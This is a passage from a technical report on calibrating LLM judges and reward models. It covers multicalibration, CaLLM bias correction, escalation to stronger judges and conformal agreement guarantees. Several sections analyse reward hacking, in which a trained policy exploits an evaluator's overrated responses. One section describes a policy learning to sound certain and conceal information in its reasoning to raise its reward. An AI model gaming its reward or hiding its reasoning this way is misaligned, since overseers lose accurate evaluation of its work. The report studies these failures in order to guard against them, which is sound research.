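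Calibrating within each prompt would require many labeled responses to every prompt, and new prompts have none. If a developer has already decided on N, a single condition is enough to close the gap on average over prompts:

average of N · u^(N−1) · (s − r) under π₀ = 0

This is a multiaccuracy test whose function depends on a response's rank among responses to the same prompt. Correcting the scores can change the ranks, so the developer would have to repeat the test after each correction.

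*Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced predictors that a developer can adapt to many loss functions without retraining. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) explains that a suitably multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor, which means that after adjustment for a particular loss, it does nearly as well as the best model in a chosen class for that loss. A developer could therefore use the same score for a strict safety filter and a lenient one. The guarantee applies to a fixed distribution of responses, so it doesn't cover a policy that learns to write different ones.

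### When calibration is only approximate

A real evaluator has some calibration error at each score, and optimization can magnify it:

gap ≤ (largest ratio π/π₀) × (average absolute calibration error within prompts)

The largest ratio is N for best-of-N. For the KL-penalised optimum with scores between 0 and 1, it is at most exp(1/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

In the earlier example where the top 1% of scores went to worthless responses, suppose each response's score is its quantile. The average calibration error is then 0.01, so with 64 candidates the gap can be at most 0.64. The selected response has an average score of 0.98 and an average true reward of 0.51, so the actual gap is 0.47.

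If the calibration error is at most α at every score for every prompt, the magnification disappears and the gap is at most α for any N, because the ratios average 1. However, the definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allows larger errors on a share α of each group. With α = 0.01, those errors could be in the top 1% of scores, which a selector with many candidates nearly always chooses from.

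Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a related bound for a judge that a developer corrects with human labels before training. With β as the strength of the KL penalty,

shortfall ≤ (1 / 2β) × (largest probability ratio) × (variance of the corrected score's error)

The shortfall is the loss in true reward, after the KL penalty, compared with training on the true reward. The ratio compares the policies that training could produce with the distribution the labeled responses were drawn from, and the variance is measured on that distribution.

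Their theoretical example shows how a small average error can lead to near-complete failure. A judge correctly gives good outputs a score of 0 but gives bad outputs a score of 1 when they are worth −1. If the original policy produces bad outputs 1% of the time, the judge's average error is only 0.02. With β = 0.1, however, the optimal policy produces bad outputs 99.6% of the time.

Checking the gap from reference data also becomes harder as N grows, because most of the weight falls on a few top-ranked responses. For best-of-N, labeling n randomly sampled responses gives about as precise an estimate as labeling n · (2N − 1) / N² selected responses. With 64 candidates, 10,000 labels on random responses give about the same precision as 310 labels on selected ones.

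In practice, reinforcement learning does not produce the exact KL-penalised optimum. Among responses with the same score, a policy may learn to write some types more easily than others. If the evaluator overrates the easier types, the policy can exploit the error even when scores are calibrated within every prompt. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* offers some reassurance from a small experiment that trained a policy on a frozen, calibrated judge. It reports an expected calibration error of 0.074 on the policy's own answers, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge based on the same model. The gap between reward and accuracy stayed flat during training. The judge was not calibrated separately for each group, so the experiment did not test multicalibration.

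### Variances and intervals by group

A calibrated score predicts the average quality of a set of responses but not how much their quality varies. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) extended multicalibration to variances and other moments. The evaluator predicts a mean m and a variance v for each response. Among responses in the same group with the same m and v, r should average m and (r − m)² should average v.

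A test of predicted variances must group responses by their predicted mean as well as their predicted variance, because the variance of a pooled group also includes the differences between its members' means. Suppose half the responses in a group are worth 0.2 and the other half 0.8. An evaluator that predicts each value exactly should report a variance of zero, but the variance across the whole group is 0.09, so a test that pooled the two halves would reject correct predictions.

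In the two-region example, the correct variances after calibration are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. These figures come from comparing scores with labels, so unlike the spread of an ensemble, they include mistakes that all the ensemble's members share. If the labels are single human ratings, the variance also includes disagreement between people, and the developer needs at least two ratings per response to separate that disagreement from the mistakes. Yes-or-no labels add no information about the variance, because an approval probability of p always implies a variance of p(1 − p).

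Chebyshev's inequality turns a mean and a variance into an interval that contains the true reward at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. The interval extends 3.16 standard deviations on each side of the mean, or 1.4 points in A and 2.8 in B. If the rewards are normally distributed, 1.645 standard deviations would be enough, so the intervals are nearly twice as wide as necessary.

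Conformal prediction, the approach UARM uses, sets the width of the interval directly. It guarantees 90% coverage on average over all responses, but not in each group. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can apply the method to each group separately. With 99 labeled responses from a group, the interval extends above and below the score by the 90th smallest absolute error. Coverage in the group then averages 90% over repeated draws of the labels, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Reducing the standard deviation to one point takes about 1,000 labels per group.

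When groups overlap, a version of the correction algorithm is needed that adjusts the interval endpoints until coverage is right in every group. Detommaso and colleagues credit several studies from 2022 and 2023 with guarantees of this kind. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach to populations the developer has not sampled, again provided that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

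A policy in training is one such changing population. *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds intervals with a target coverage of 90% and updates them during training without new reward labels. In its small word-selection task, a separate model estimates how much more likely the current policy is than the initial one to produce each kind of response, and the method reweights the original calibration errors by that estimate. It caps the weights at their 95th percentile for numerical stability. The cap gives too little weight to the kinds of response the policy has moved furthest toward, so the intervals may be least reliable for those responses.

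## Do multicalibrated judges work better in practice?

On fixed sets of human judgments, multicalibrated judges have much more accurate confidence scores than uncorrected ones, and they pick the preferred response somewhat more often. Ordinary calibration, which ignores groups, accounts for a large part of the improvement in confidence scores. None of the studies below trained a policy against a multicalibrated evaluator, so the benefit for training is still a theoretical prediction.

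Detommaso and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 with scores that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They formed groups by clustering embeddings and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt is ambiguous. They tested four language models on six question sets. On every set, the standard correction algorithm had a higher mean squared error than plain calibration, because it fitted noise in small subsets of the data. Two more robust methods, one of which guarantees only multiaccuracy, did better. On every set, at least one of them matched or beat the best plain method, but they reduced the error by at most about 0.004. By comparison, plain calibration alone cut the error on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 0.305 to 0.228.

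### Turning biases into groups

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* introduces CaLLM, a method that applies multicalibration to judges that compare two responses. The judge outputs its confidence that people would prefer the first response, and CaLLM corrects that number using human labels. A bias is a gap between the judge's confidence and how often people actually prefer the first response, among comparisons in the same group and confidence range.

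Every comparison has a first and a second response, so position alone doesn't divide comparisons into groups. The paper therefore orders the two responses, here called A and B, by a rule unrelated to the human label or the judge's verdict, such as the alphabetical order of the models that wrote them.

| Suspected bias | Groups of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Position | The judge sees A first, or sees it second |
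| Length | A is shorter than B, equally long, or longer |
| Model family | The judge's own family wrote neither response, only A, only B, or both |

Suppose the judge is 60% confident in A in a set of comparisons where A is longer, but people prefer A in only 45% of them. Correcting the confidence to 45% also changes the verdict from A to B. A group correction can therefore make a pairwise judge more accurate as well as better calibrated.

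CaLLM can also run without a list of groups. It embeds each response, subtracts one embedding from the other, and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. It then passes these numbers and the judge's original confidence to the method from *MCGrad* (2025), which uses decision trees to find and correct sets of comparisons where the confidence is systematically wrong.

The subtraction suppresses what the two responses share, which probably includes much of the information about subject and language. The method is therefore better suited to errors that depend on differences between responses than to errors that depend on the prompt. A developer worried about errors in Swahili would do better to define Swahili as a group.

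### What the correction can miss

The paper proves a limit on the bias that remains in any group, whether or not anyone has named it. In words, within a confidence band,

leftover bias ≤ [remaining calibration error + band share × (hidden error × hidden membership + misfit × visible error)] / share of comparisons in both the group and the band

The band share is the fraction of all comparisons that fall in the band. Hidden error is the part of the judge's error that the embeddings and base score can't predict, and hidden membership is the part of group membership they can't predict. Misfit measures how poorly the correction's functions approximate the predictable part of membership. Visible error is the systematic error that these functions don't remove, plus an allowance for imperfect multicalibration.

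Because the hidden terms are multiplied together, a group can be safe even if the embeddings don't reveal who belongs to it, as long as they reveal the judge's errors. If they reveal neither, the bias can remain. Suppose people prefer the first response in 70% of comparisons in a group that makes up a fifth of the data, and in 45% of the rest. A judge that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated overall, since 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50, but it is wrong by 20 points in the group. If the embeddings contain no information about the group, no correction based on them can detect this error. The paper proves that such cases exist for groups of any size.

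Naming the group makes membership in it an input to the correction. Hidden membership and misfit then both become zero, leaving only the remaining calibration error divided by the share of all comparisons that fall in both the group and the band. This share is small for a rare group, so the guarantee for that group is weak even after it is named.

Another theorem gives a lower bound on how much the correction changes accuracy. For example, if the correction changes 10% of verdicts and its confidence in the new winners averages 60%, accuracy rises by at least 10% × (60% − 40%) = 2 percentage points, minus an allowance for imperfect multicalibration.

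### Five sets of human preferences

The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. CaLLM was fitted on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest, with all comparisons for a prompt kept on the same side of the split. A group's multicalibration error is the range of the running total of its errors, with comparisons sorted by confidence. The table gives this error for the worst length group, in percent. Temperature scaling is a simple calibration method that makes all confidences more or less extreme by a single factor.

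| Dataset | Comparisons | Raw judge | Temperature scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM with groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,900 | 22.5 | 19.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

The evidence for group corrections is strongest here, because a single factor can't correct an error that depends on which response is longer. Specifying the groups roughly halved the remaining error on the three largest datasets.

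Much of the improvement for position and model family can be achieved without using groups. On ArenaExpl, the raw judge's error was 16.11% for position, for family, and for 1,000 groups formed automatically from embeddings, which suggests that general overconfidence determined all three. Temperature scaling alone reduced the position error to 6.6%, and CaLLM reduced it to 3.7%. The paper reports that CaLLM reduced the raw judge's error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family, but these reductions include the removal of general overconfidence.

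Even so, CaLLM had a lower error than temperature scaling in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. It also beat four methods designed for particular biases in 11 of the 14, and its three losses were all on the two smallest datasets. One of these four methods, which averages the judge's confidence over both orders of the responses, requires no human labels.

After correction, a strict significance test found no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of the 14 combinations, and all 14 passed once the groups were named. The uncorrected judge had already passed in five, including all three on MT-Bench, even though its errors there were between 12% and 16%. Because MT-Bench is so small, passing the test on it is weak evidence that a judge is well calibrated.

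The next table shows accuracy and log loss. Log loss is the quantity that reward models minimise in training, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy: raw | Temperature | CaLLM | Log loss: raw | Temperature | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 63% | 64% | 69% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| ArenaExpl | 63% | 65% | 68% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| PPE | 64% | 65% | 67% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
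| RewardBench | 86% | 88% | 93% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 79% | 80% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

A judge that always reported 50% would have a log loss of 0.69. The raw judge did worse than that on three datasets, although it picked the preferred response more often than chance. Temperature scaling achieved more than half of CaLLM's improvement in log loss on every dataset except RewardBench.

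On average, CaLLM was 4.6 points more accurate than the raw judge. Some of that gain may come from how the experiments handled scores, such as ties at 50%, because temperature scaling was also one or two points more accurate than the raw judge even though it can't change which response wins. CaLLM was 3.2 points more accurate than temperature scaling on average.

Multicalibration may not be the main cause of that gain. CaLLM's decision trees are trained on embeddings and up to 59,000 human labels, so they can learn what people prefer directly, much as a small reward model would. Two other multicalibration methods, which used clusters as groups, stayed within about a point of temperature scaling's accuracy. The paper doesn't compare CaLLM with a reward model trained on the same labels and embeddings, a comparison that would show how much multicalibration contributes.

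Bias also fell with a weaker judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose position error on ArenaExpl dropped from 41.0% to 6.8%, or to 2.4% when the groups were named. CaLLM also works without access to the judge's internals. Using embeddings from a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model, it still beat the best of the four bias-specific methods in 10 of the 14 combinations.

### Groups based on how a model reasons

Fedorova and colleagues use groups to predict whether answers from Qwen3-8B are correct. The starting score is the probability that Qwen3-8B assigns to "True" rather than "False" when asked about its own answer. They form topic groups by clustering question embeddings. They form another ten groups from yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects itself or checks a step independently. A second model, Gemma4-31B, answers these questions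 from the reasoning alone.

The table gives Brier scores, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The second row is this report's own calculation from Qwen3-8B's accuracy on each set, which ranged from 83% on MMLU to 21% on PopQA.

| Prediction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Average accuracy, reported for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
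| Plain calibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Plain calibration again produced most of the improvement over the raw score. On the two MMLU sets, however, it barely beat reporting the average accuracy for every answer, so the raw score contained little information about which answers were right. The groups supplied that information. Two answers with the same raw score can get different corrected scores if only one came from hesitant reasoning, so here the correction also improves the ranking.

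Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. The gain was smaller when Qwen3-4B, rather than Gemma, answered the questions about reasoning, but it appeared on all four sets.

Adding a group can make the final scores much worse, as an example from Fedorova and colleagues shows. It has three equally common cases, with true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 and initial scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two cases, the algorithm corrects the scores to 1, 0 and 0.2. If a developer adds a group that contains all three, the algorithm starts with the largest available correction, which raises both scores of 0.2 to 0.8. All three cases now score 0.8, and the algorithm stops because the remaining error in each group is within the example's loose tolerance.

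In a test on unsafe responses, adding 15 questions about reasoning to the topic groups improved the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.102, but calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106. That increase was measured imprecisely and could be due to chance.

### When correction is unnecessary or unreliable

Some models may need no group correction. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran 40,000 experiments on eight datasets and found that models with good overall calibration tend to be fairly well multicalibrated already. When they tested a model without correction, they added the labels reserved for correction to its training data. This made the comparison fair, because a developer can't use the same labels for both training and multicalibration.

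*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why minimizing loss can also produce multicalibration. If a network systematically overrates some simple group, a slightly larger network could correct this and achieve a lower loss. So if a network's loss is already close to the lowest possible for its size, and a larger network would hardly reduce it, the network can't have large errors of this kind.

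This argument applies best to reward models, which learn from human comparisons by minimising a loss. It covers their preference probabilities on inputs like the training data, but not their absolute scores, which can shift between languages without changing the loss. It applies much less to prompted judges, because nobody has fitted their stated confidence to the relevant human labels. The raw judge's log losses in the CaLLM experiments show how poor that confidence can be. The language models in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* also had at most 90 million parameters, far fewer than current evaluators.

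Rare groups are a problem for any method. A group that makes up 5% of MT-Bench has about 35 comparisons, which is only enough to estimate a preference rate to within about 17 percentage points. A correction based on so few labels can add uneven noise of its own, because its errors will be largest in the groups with the fewest labels.

Human labels may also be less reliable in the regions where the evaluator is weak. Suppose labelers mislabel 5% of English answers and 30% of Swahili ones, with the same error rates for good and bad answers. If 90% of the answers in each language are good, labelers will mark 86% of the English answers as good but only 66% of the Swahili ones. An evaluator calibrated to these labels would underrate the Swahili answers by 24 points, and an audit with the same kind of labels would miss the error. Knowing the Swahili error rate would be enough to correct the estimate,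 since (0.66 − 0.30) / (1 − 2 × 0.30) = 0.90, but knowing only the average error rate over both languages would not.

According to *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026), existing multicalibration methods assume clean labels. The paper derives corrections for several kinds of incomplete label. In one case, the available data are a sample of confirmed good responses, a sample of unlabeled responses, and the overall share of good responses. Suppose that share is 40%, and 10% of the confirmed good responses are in Swahili with scores near 0.75. Good responses in this group then make up 4% of all responses. If 6% of the unlabeled responses fall in the same group, 4/6 of the group, or 67%, are good, and the scores are about eight points too high. This method needs no label on any particular Swahili answer, but it needs the correct overall share and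 a representative sample of good responses. If people recognise good Swahili answers less often than good English ones, both the sample and the correction will be skewed.

Labels can also be consistently wrong. CaLLM defines length bias as a departure from human preferences, so if people overrate long answers, a perfectly corrected judge will overrate them too.

### Training a policy against the corrected scores

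The closest experiment to training a policy against a multicalibrated judge is a small test in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, where the reward did not rise above the policy's true accuracy during training. That judge was calibrated overall, not by group. Fedorova and colleagues avoid using their scores as a reward so that the model has no incentive to manipulate its reasoning. If hesitant reasoning lowered the reward, a policy could learn to sound certain without becoming more accurate, and grouping answers by their reasoning would no longer help identify errors. They cite evidence that training can lead models to conceal information in this way.

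CaLLM would also need adapting, because it returns the probability that one response beats another, while most reinforcement learning needs a score for a single response. A developer could use the probability of beating a fixed reference response as the score. But the tests used pairs of responses from existing models, so they don't show whether the probabilities would stay calibrated when one response came from a policy trained to beat the other.

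Tests on fixed data can directly support some uses of a judge. They show how far to trust its confidence on similar inputs, for example when a developer keeps only the comparisons with a clear winner. They could also evaluate best-of-N, because all the candidates come from the reference policy and people can label the ones the judge selects. CaLLM's experiments did not include a best-of-N test.

Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of responses. Fedorova and colleagues tested how corrections handle a change of distribution by fitting them on one question set and applying them to another. Corrections that used both topic and reasoning groups beat the raw score in 11 of 12 pairings. The exception was the transfer from PopQA, where Qwen3-8B is usually wrong, to MMLU, where it is usually right. There, the Brier score worsened from 0.233 for the raw score to 0.269 with both kinds of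 group, 0.432 with topic groups alone, and 0.240 with reasoning groups alone. Groups based on how a model answers may therefore work better after a change of distribution than groups based on subject.

Even this is an easier test than training, because nobody chose the new questions to exploit the evaluator's errors. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not hold for adversarially generated prompts, and training similarly pushes a policy toward responses that score well, including ones the evaluator overrates. A direct test would train the same policy against raw, plainly calibrated and multicalibrated versions of one judge, and measure the results with an answer key or fresh human labels. The test needs the plainly calibrated version because plain calibration accounts for so much of the improvement on fixed data.

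## Where should scarce human labels and stronger judges be spent?

A noisy region should get somewhat more than its share of human labels if the developer wants an accurate overall average, and most of them if every region needs a guarantee or the policy may move into that region. Stronger judges are most useful on cases where the cheap evaluator is uncertain and the stronger judge does much better.

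### Dividing labels between regions

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 human labels to estimate an evaluator's average error. Region k makes up a share w_k of the data, its errors have a standard deviation of σ_k, and it gets n_k labels. The estimate then has

variance = Σ w_k² · σ_k² / n_k

One more label in region k lowers the variance by about w_k²σ_k² / n_k². Moving labels between regions stops helping when this reduction is equal in every region, which happens when n_k is proportional to w_k · σ_k. For example, if two regions have shares (w_k) of 90% and 10% and spreads (σ_k) of 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.27 and 0.09, so the small region should get 0.09 / 0.36 = 25% of the labels.

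A guarantee for the worst region requires a different split of the labels. The standard error within a region is σ_k / √n_k, so equal precision requires labels in proportion to σ_k². This is 0.09 for the large region and 0.81 for the small one, so the small region gets 90% of the labels.

If the developer expects training to increase the noisy region's share to 60%, the products become 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the noisy region should get 82%. The table gives the standard errors for each split.

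| Aim | Labels in the noisy region | Quiet region | Noisy region | Overall, before training | Overall, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the current data | 100 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| Best current average | 250 | 0.011 | 0.057 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Best average after training | 818 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Best worst region | 900 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.022 |

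For estimating the current average, the best split is only slightly better than dividing labels in proportion to the data, which would need 1,250 labels for the same precision. The choice of split matters much more after training. The worst-region split then does almost as well as the one designed for the new mix, and it doesn't require forecasting that mix. These figures assume that the average error within each region stays the same. But a policy can also move toward overrated responses within a region, so the developer should save some labels for the policy's later outputs.

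The developer can estimate the spreads roughly from a small pilot sample. Underestimating the noisy region's spread by half would raise the variance of the current average by only 9%. If labels cost more in one region, the developer should divide that region's product by the square root of the cost per label. If labels in the noisy region cost four times as much as elsewhere, that region would get 14% of the labels and 40% of the money.

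Oversampling a region also changes the mix of the labeled data, which makes some corrections inaccurate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. In a labeled set where half the answers are good, 82% of the accepted answers and 11% of the rejected ones are good. Applying those two percentages to a test set where 80% of the answers are good gives an estimate of 65%. The judge accepts 76% of the test set, so using its acceptance rates for good and bad answers instead gives the correct estimate, (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 80%. This works only if those two rates are the same in both sets, so a developer whose judge is unevenly reliable should apply the correction in each region separately.

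### Few precise labels or many rough ones

A developer can also choose between paying experts and buying more labels from less careful annotators. *On Training in Imagination* analyses this choice for basic policy-gradient training. If a label costs c and has noise variance σ²(c), a budget B pays for B/c labeled responses. The variance that label noise adds to the training signal is then at most proportional to

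c · σ²(c) / B

The best label is therefore the one with the lowest product of cost and noise variance. Suppose a crowd worker's label costs $1 and has a variance of 4, for a product of 4, while an expert's label costs $10. If the expert's variance is 0.25, the expert's product is 2.5 and the expert's label is better. If the expert's variance is 1, the product is 10 and the crowd worker's label is better.

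| How noise variance falls as cost rises | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Faster than 1/c | The most precise labels available |
| In proportion to 1/c, as when averaging independent annotators | No difference |
| More slowly than 1/c | The cheapest labels |
| In a straight line to zero at some finite price | Either extreme, with the middle worst |
| Toward a floor that money can't remove | The cheapest labels |

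The formula leaves out the cost of generating responses. Including that cost would make the cheapest labels less attractive than the table suggests. The formula also assumes that label errors average zero, are independent and have the same spread in every region. If the spread varies, a developer can compare the products separately in each region. Experts may be worth their price on legal questions, where knowledge removes much of the error. Many cheap labels are better for questions of taste, where people disagree even when they judge carefully.

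### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Escalation means accepting the cheap evaluator's verdict when it is confident and passing the other cases to a stronger judge or a person. The gain in accuracy is

share passed on × (stronger judge's accuracy − cheap evaluator's accuracy, both on those cases)

Low confidence is therefore not enough. If people disagree about a case, a stronger judge may do no better.

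Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose their uncertainty measure with this in mind in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reads two responses together and predicts the gap in quality. Its uncertainty depends on how far the pair lies from the 6,766 training pairs, calculated much as in a Bayesian last layer. A small predicted gap doesn't count as uncertainty, because it may only mean that people disagree about which response is better. Pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model. The table compares this rule with sending DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

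| Benchmark | Pairs passed on | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

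Passing on 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs achieved 86% of the possible improvement. The gains varied widely by task. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads an evaluator, passing on 44.1% of pairs raised accuracy by 24 points in both mathematics and code, six in chat and less than two in safety, where the reward model was already 91% accurate.

DeepSeek-R1 also takes longer on uncertain pairs, so counting calls understates the rule's running time. The rule still did better than random selection in about the same time, reaching 90.6% on RewardBench in 540 seconds, compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds.

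The evidence from training a policy is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on about 20,000 prompts. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when 18.3% of comparisons were sent to DeepSeek-R1 because the reward model was uncertain about them. Sending a similar share at random gave 28.5%. Sending 6.4% at random gave only 26.5%, below the reward model alone, even though it replaced weak verdicts with better ones on average. Chance may therefore move these scores by a point or two. The drop may also have occurred because the method turns every clear DeepSeek-R1 verdict into the same large reward gap, however close the two responses were.

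Escalating only uncertain cases to a stronger judge can't correct errors that the weaker evaluator makes confidently. A policy that learns to write responses the evaluator confidently overrates will keep its undeserved reward, because those responses never reach the stronger judge. The developer could detect this by sending a small random sample of confident cases to a person.

### Guaranteed agreement with people

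A developer may want to know in advance how often the accepted verdicts will match human ones. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method that guarantees

P(judge agrees with people, given that it does not abstain) ≥ 1 − α

The developer collects a few hundred human labels, starts with a very strict confidence threshold, and lowers it as long as the upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate stays below α. Certifying at most 10% disagreement with 90% confidence from 100 accepted cases requires that the judge disagreed with people on no more than five of them.

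Jung and colleagues measure a judge's confidence by prompting it up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaging the resulting probabilities. Each case starts with Mistral-7B. If its confidence is too low, the case moves to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system abstains. The table shows the results over 1,000 random splits of the data. "Simple threshold" means the lowest GPT-4 threshold that met the target on the labeled cases, with no allowance for sampling error.

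| Data and target agreement | Method | Cases decided | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| | Simple threshold | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | Cascade with guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat, 85% | GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| | Simple threshold | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | Cascade with guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The guarantee barely reduced the number of cases decided, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts on chat. These judges are old, but the method works with any judge that gives a usable confidence estimate.

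People also found the undecided cases harder. On chat, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90% on the decided ones. One person's label for an escalated case is therefore not a reliable substitute for the majority view, so some cases may need several labels.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts more cases by offering a weaker guarantee. It keeps the error rate below α on average over possible calibration sets, but doesn't guarantee this with high probability for the particular set a developer has. With α = 10% and 100 accepted calibration cases, its rule allows nine errors instead of five. It measures confidence by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses. In tests with four open models, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so close to the limit that many individual splits probably exceeded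 it. The share of cases decided ranged from 25% for the weakest judge on MT-Bench to 98% for one of the stronger judges on RewardBench.

Several methods extend the idea. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second mode of evaluation on uncertain cases before abstaining, so it decides more cases. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two options by narrowing the list before picking a winner.

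As with conformal intervals, an overall guarantee can hold even when one region has a much higher error rate. The remedy is again to set a separate threshold for each region, using labels from that region. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) provides guarantees for separate kinds of input and renews them when the inputs change.

### When the mix of tasks changes

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation, in which the new responses came from different language models than the labeled ones. The target was still met in more than 90% of splits.

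Moving to a different task does more damage. In *CS-WCP*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) built sets of possible verdicts on a judge ("correct", "incorrect" or both) that were meant to include the true verdict at least 90% of the time. A set with both verdicts amounts to abstention. Standard sets fell short of 90% in 128 of 336 transfers from one task to another. The new method, which allows for uncertainty about how common each group of inputs is in the new task, cut the failures to 48 but gave a definite answer on only about 13% of cases. Tuning a simpler group-based method with 60 labels from the new task left 11 failures and gave a definite answer on about 8%.

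Shihab and Afrin also prove that better statistics can't remove the need for labels from a new task. If the judge's accuracy on that task could be anything, a method that guarantees 90% coverage without such labels must leave at least 80% of cases undecided. A developer who extends a judge to a new language or subject should therefore expect to pay for labels there.

### Keeping or discarding weak judges

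Developers with many judges often keep only the most accurate ones. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping nearly all of them and using human labels to learn how much each one's verdict is worth. If judges make independent errors, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is

log[p / (1 − p)]

The log-odds of a judge being right are 0.85 for a judge that is right 70% of the time, zero for one that guesses, and −0.85 for one that is right 30% of the time. Once reversed, the last judge's verdicts are as informative as the first's. Li proves that if the judges' reliability is known exactly, adding a judge can't worsen the best achievable log loss.

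The experiments used half the labeled pairs to set the weights and calibrate the combined score, and the other half to test it. The table shows the log loss after calibration.

| Benchmark | Judges | All judges | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel also needed fewer labels. On RewardBench it reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five best judges needed more than 300. Before calibration, however, the five best judges were more accurate. On JudgeBench they picked the correct response in 79.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for the full panel.

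The calibrated results are too good to be convincing. Calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. Calibration only changes how the size of a majority translates into a probability, so it normally can't correct every pair that most judges got wrong. It could if the correct answer had the same label in nearly every pair, because the calibrated score could then give that label each time. In that case, the tiny losses mainly measure how quickly each panel's score settled on a constant answer. Li's experiments are therefore weak evidence for keeping the full panel, although the theoretical argument still holds.

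Uneven reliability is a better reason not to discard judges by overall accuracy. Suppose the best judge for Swahili is right on 95% of Swahili pairs but only 56% of the rest, and Swahili makes up 10% of the data. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so a developer who kept only the top five judges would probably drop it. With separate weights for each language, its verdict would have a weight of 2.94 in Swahili and 0.24 elsewhere. About 20 labeled Swahili pairs would usually be enough to tell whether a single judge's accuracy is 95% or 56%. A developer who compares dozens of judges needs more, because the top scorer on 20 pairs may just have been lucky.
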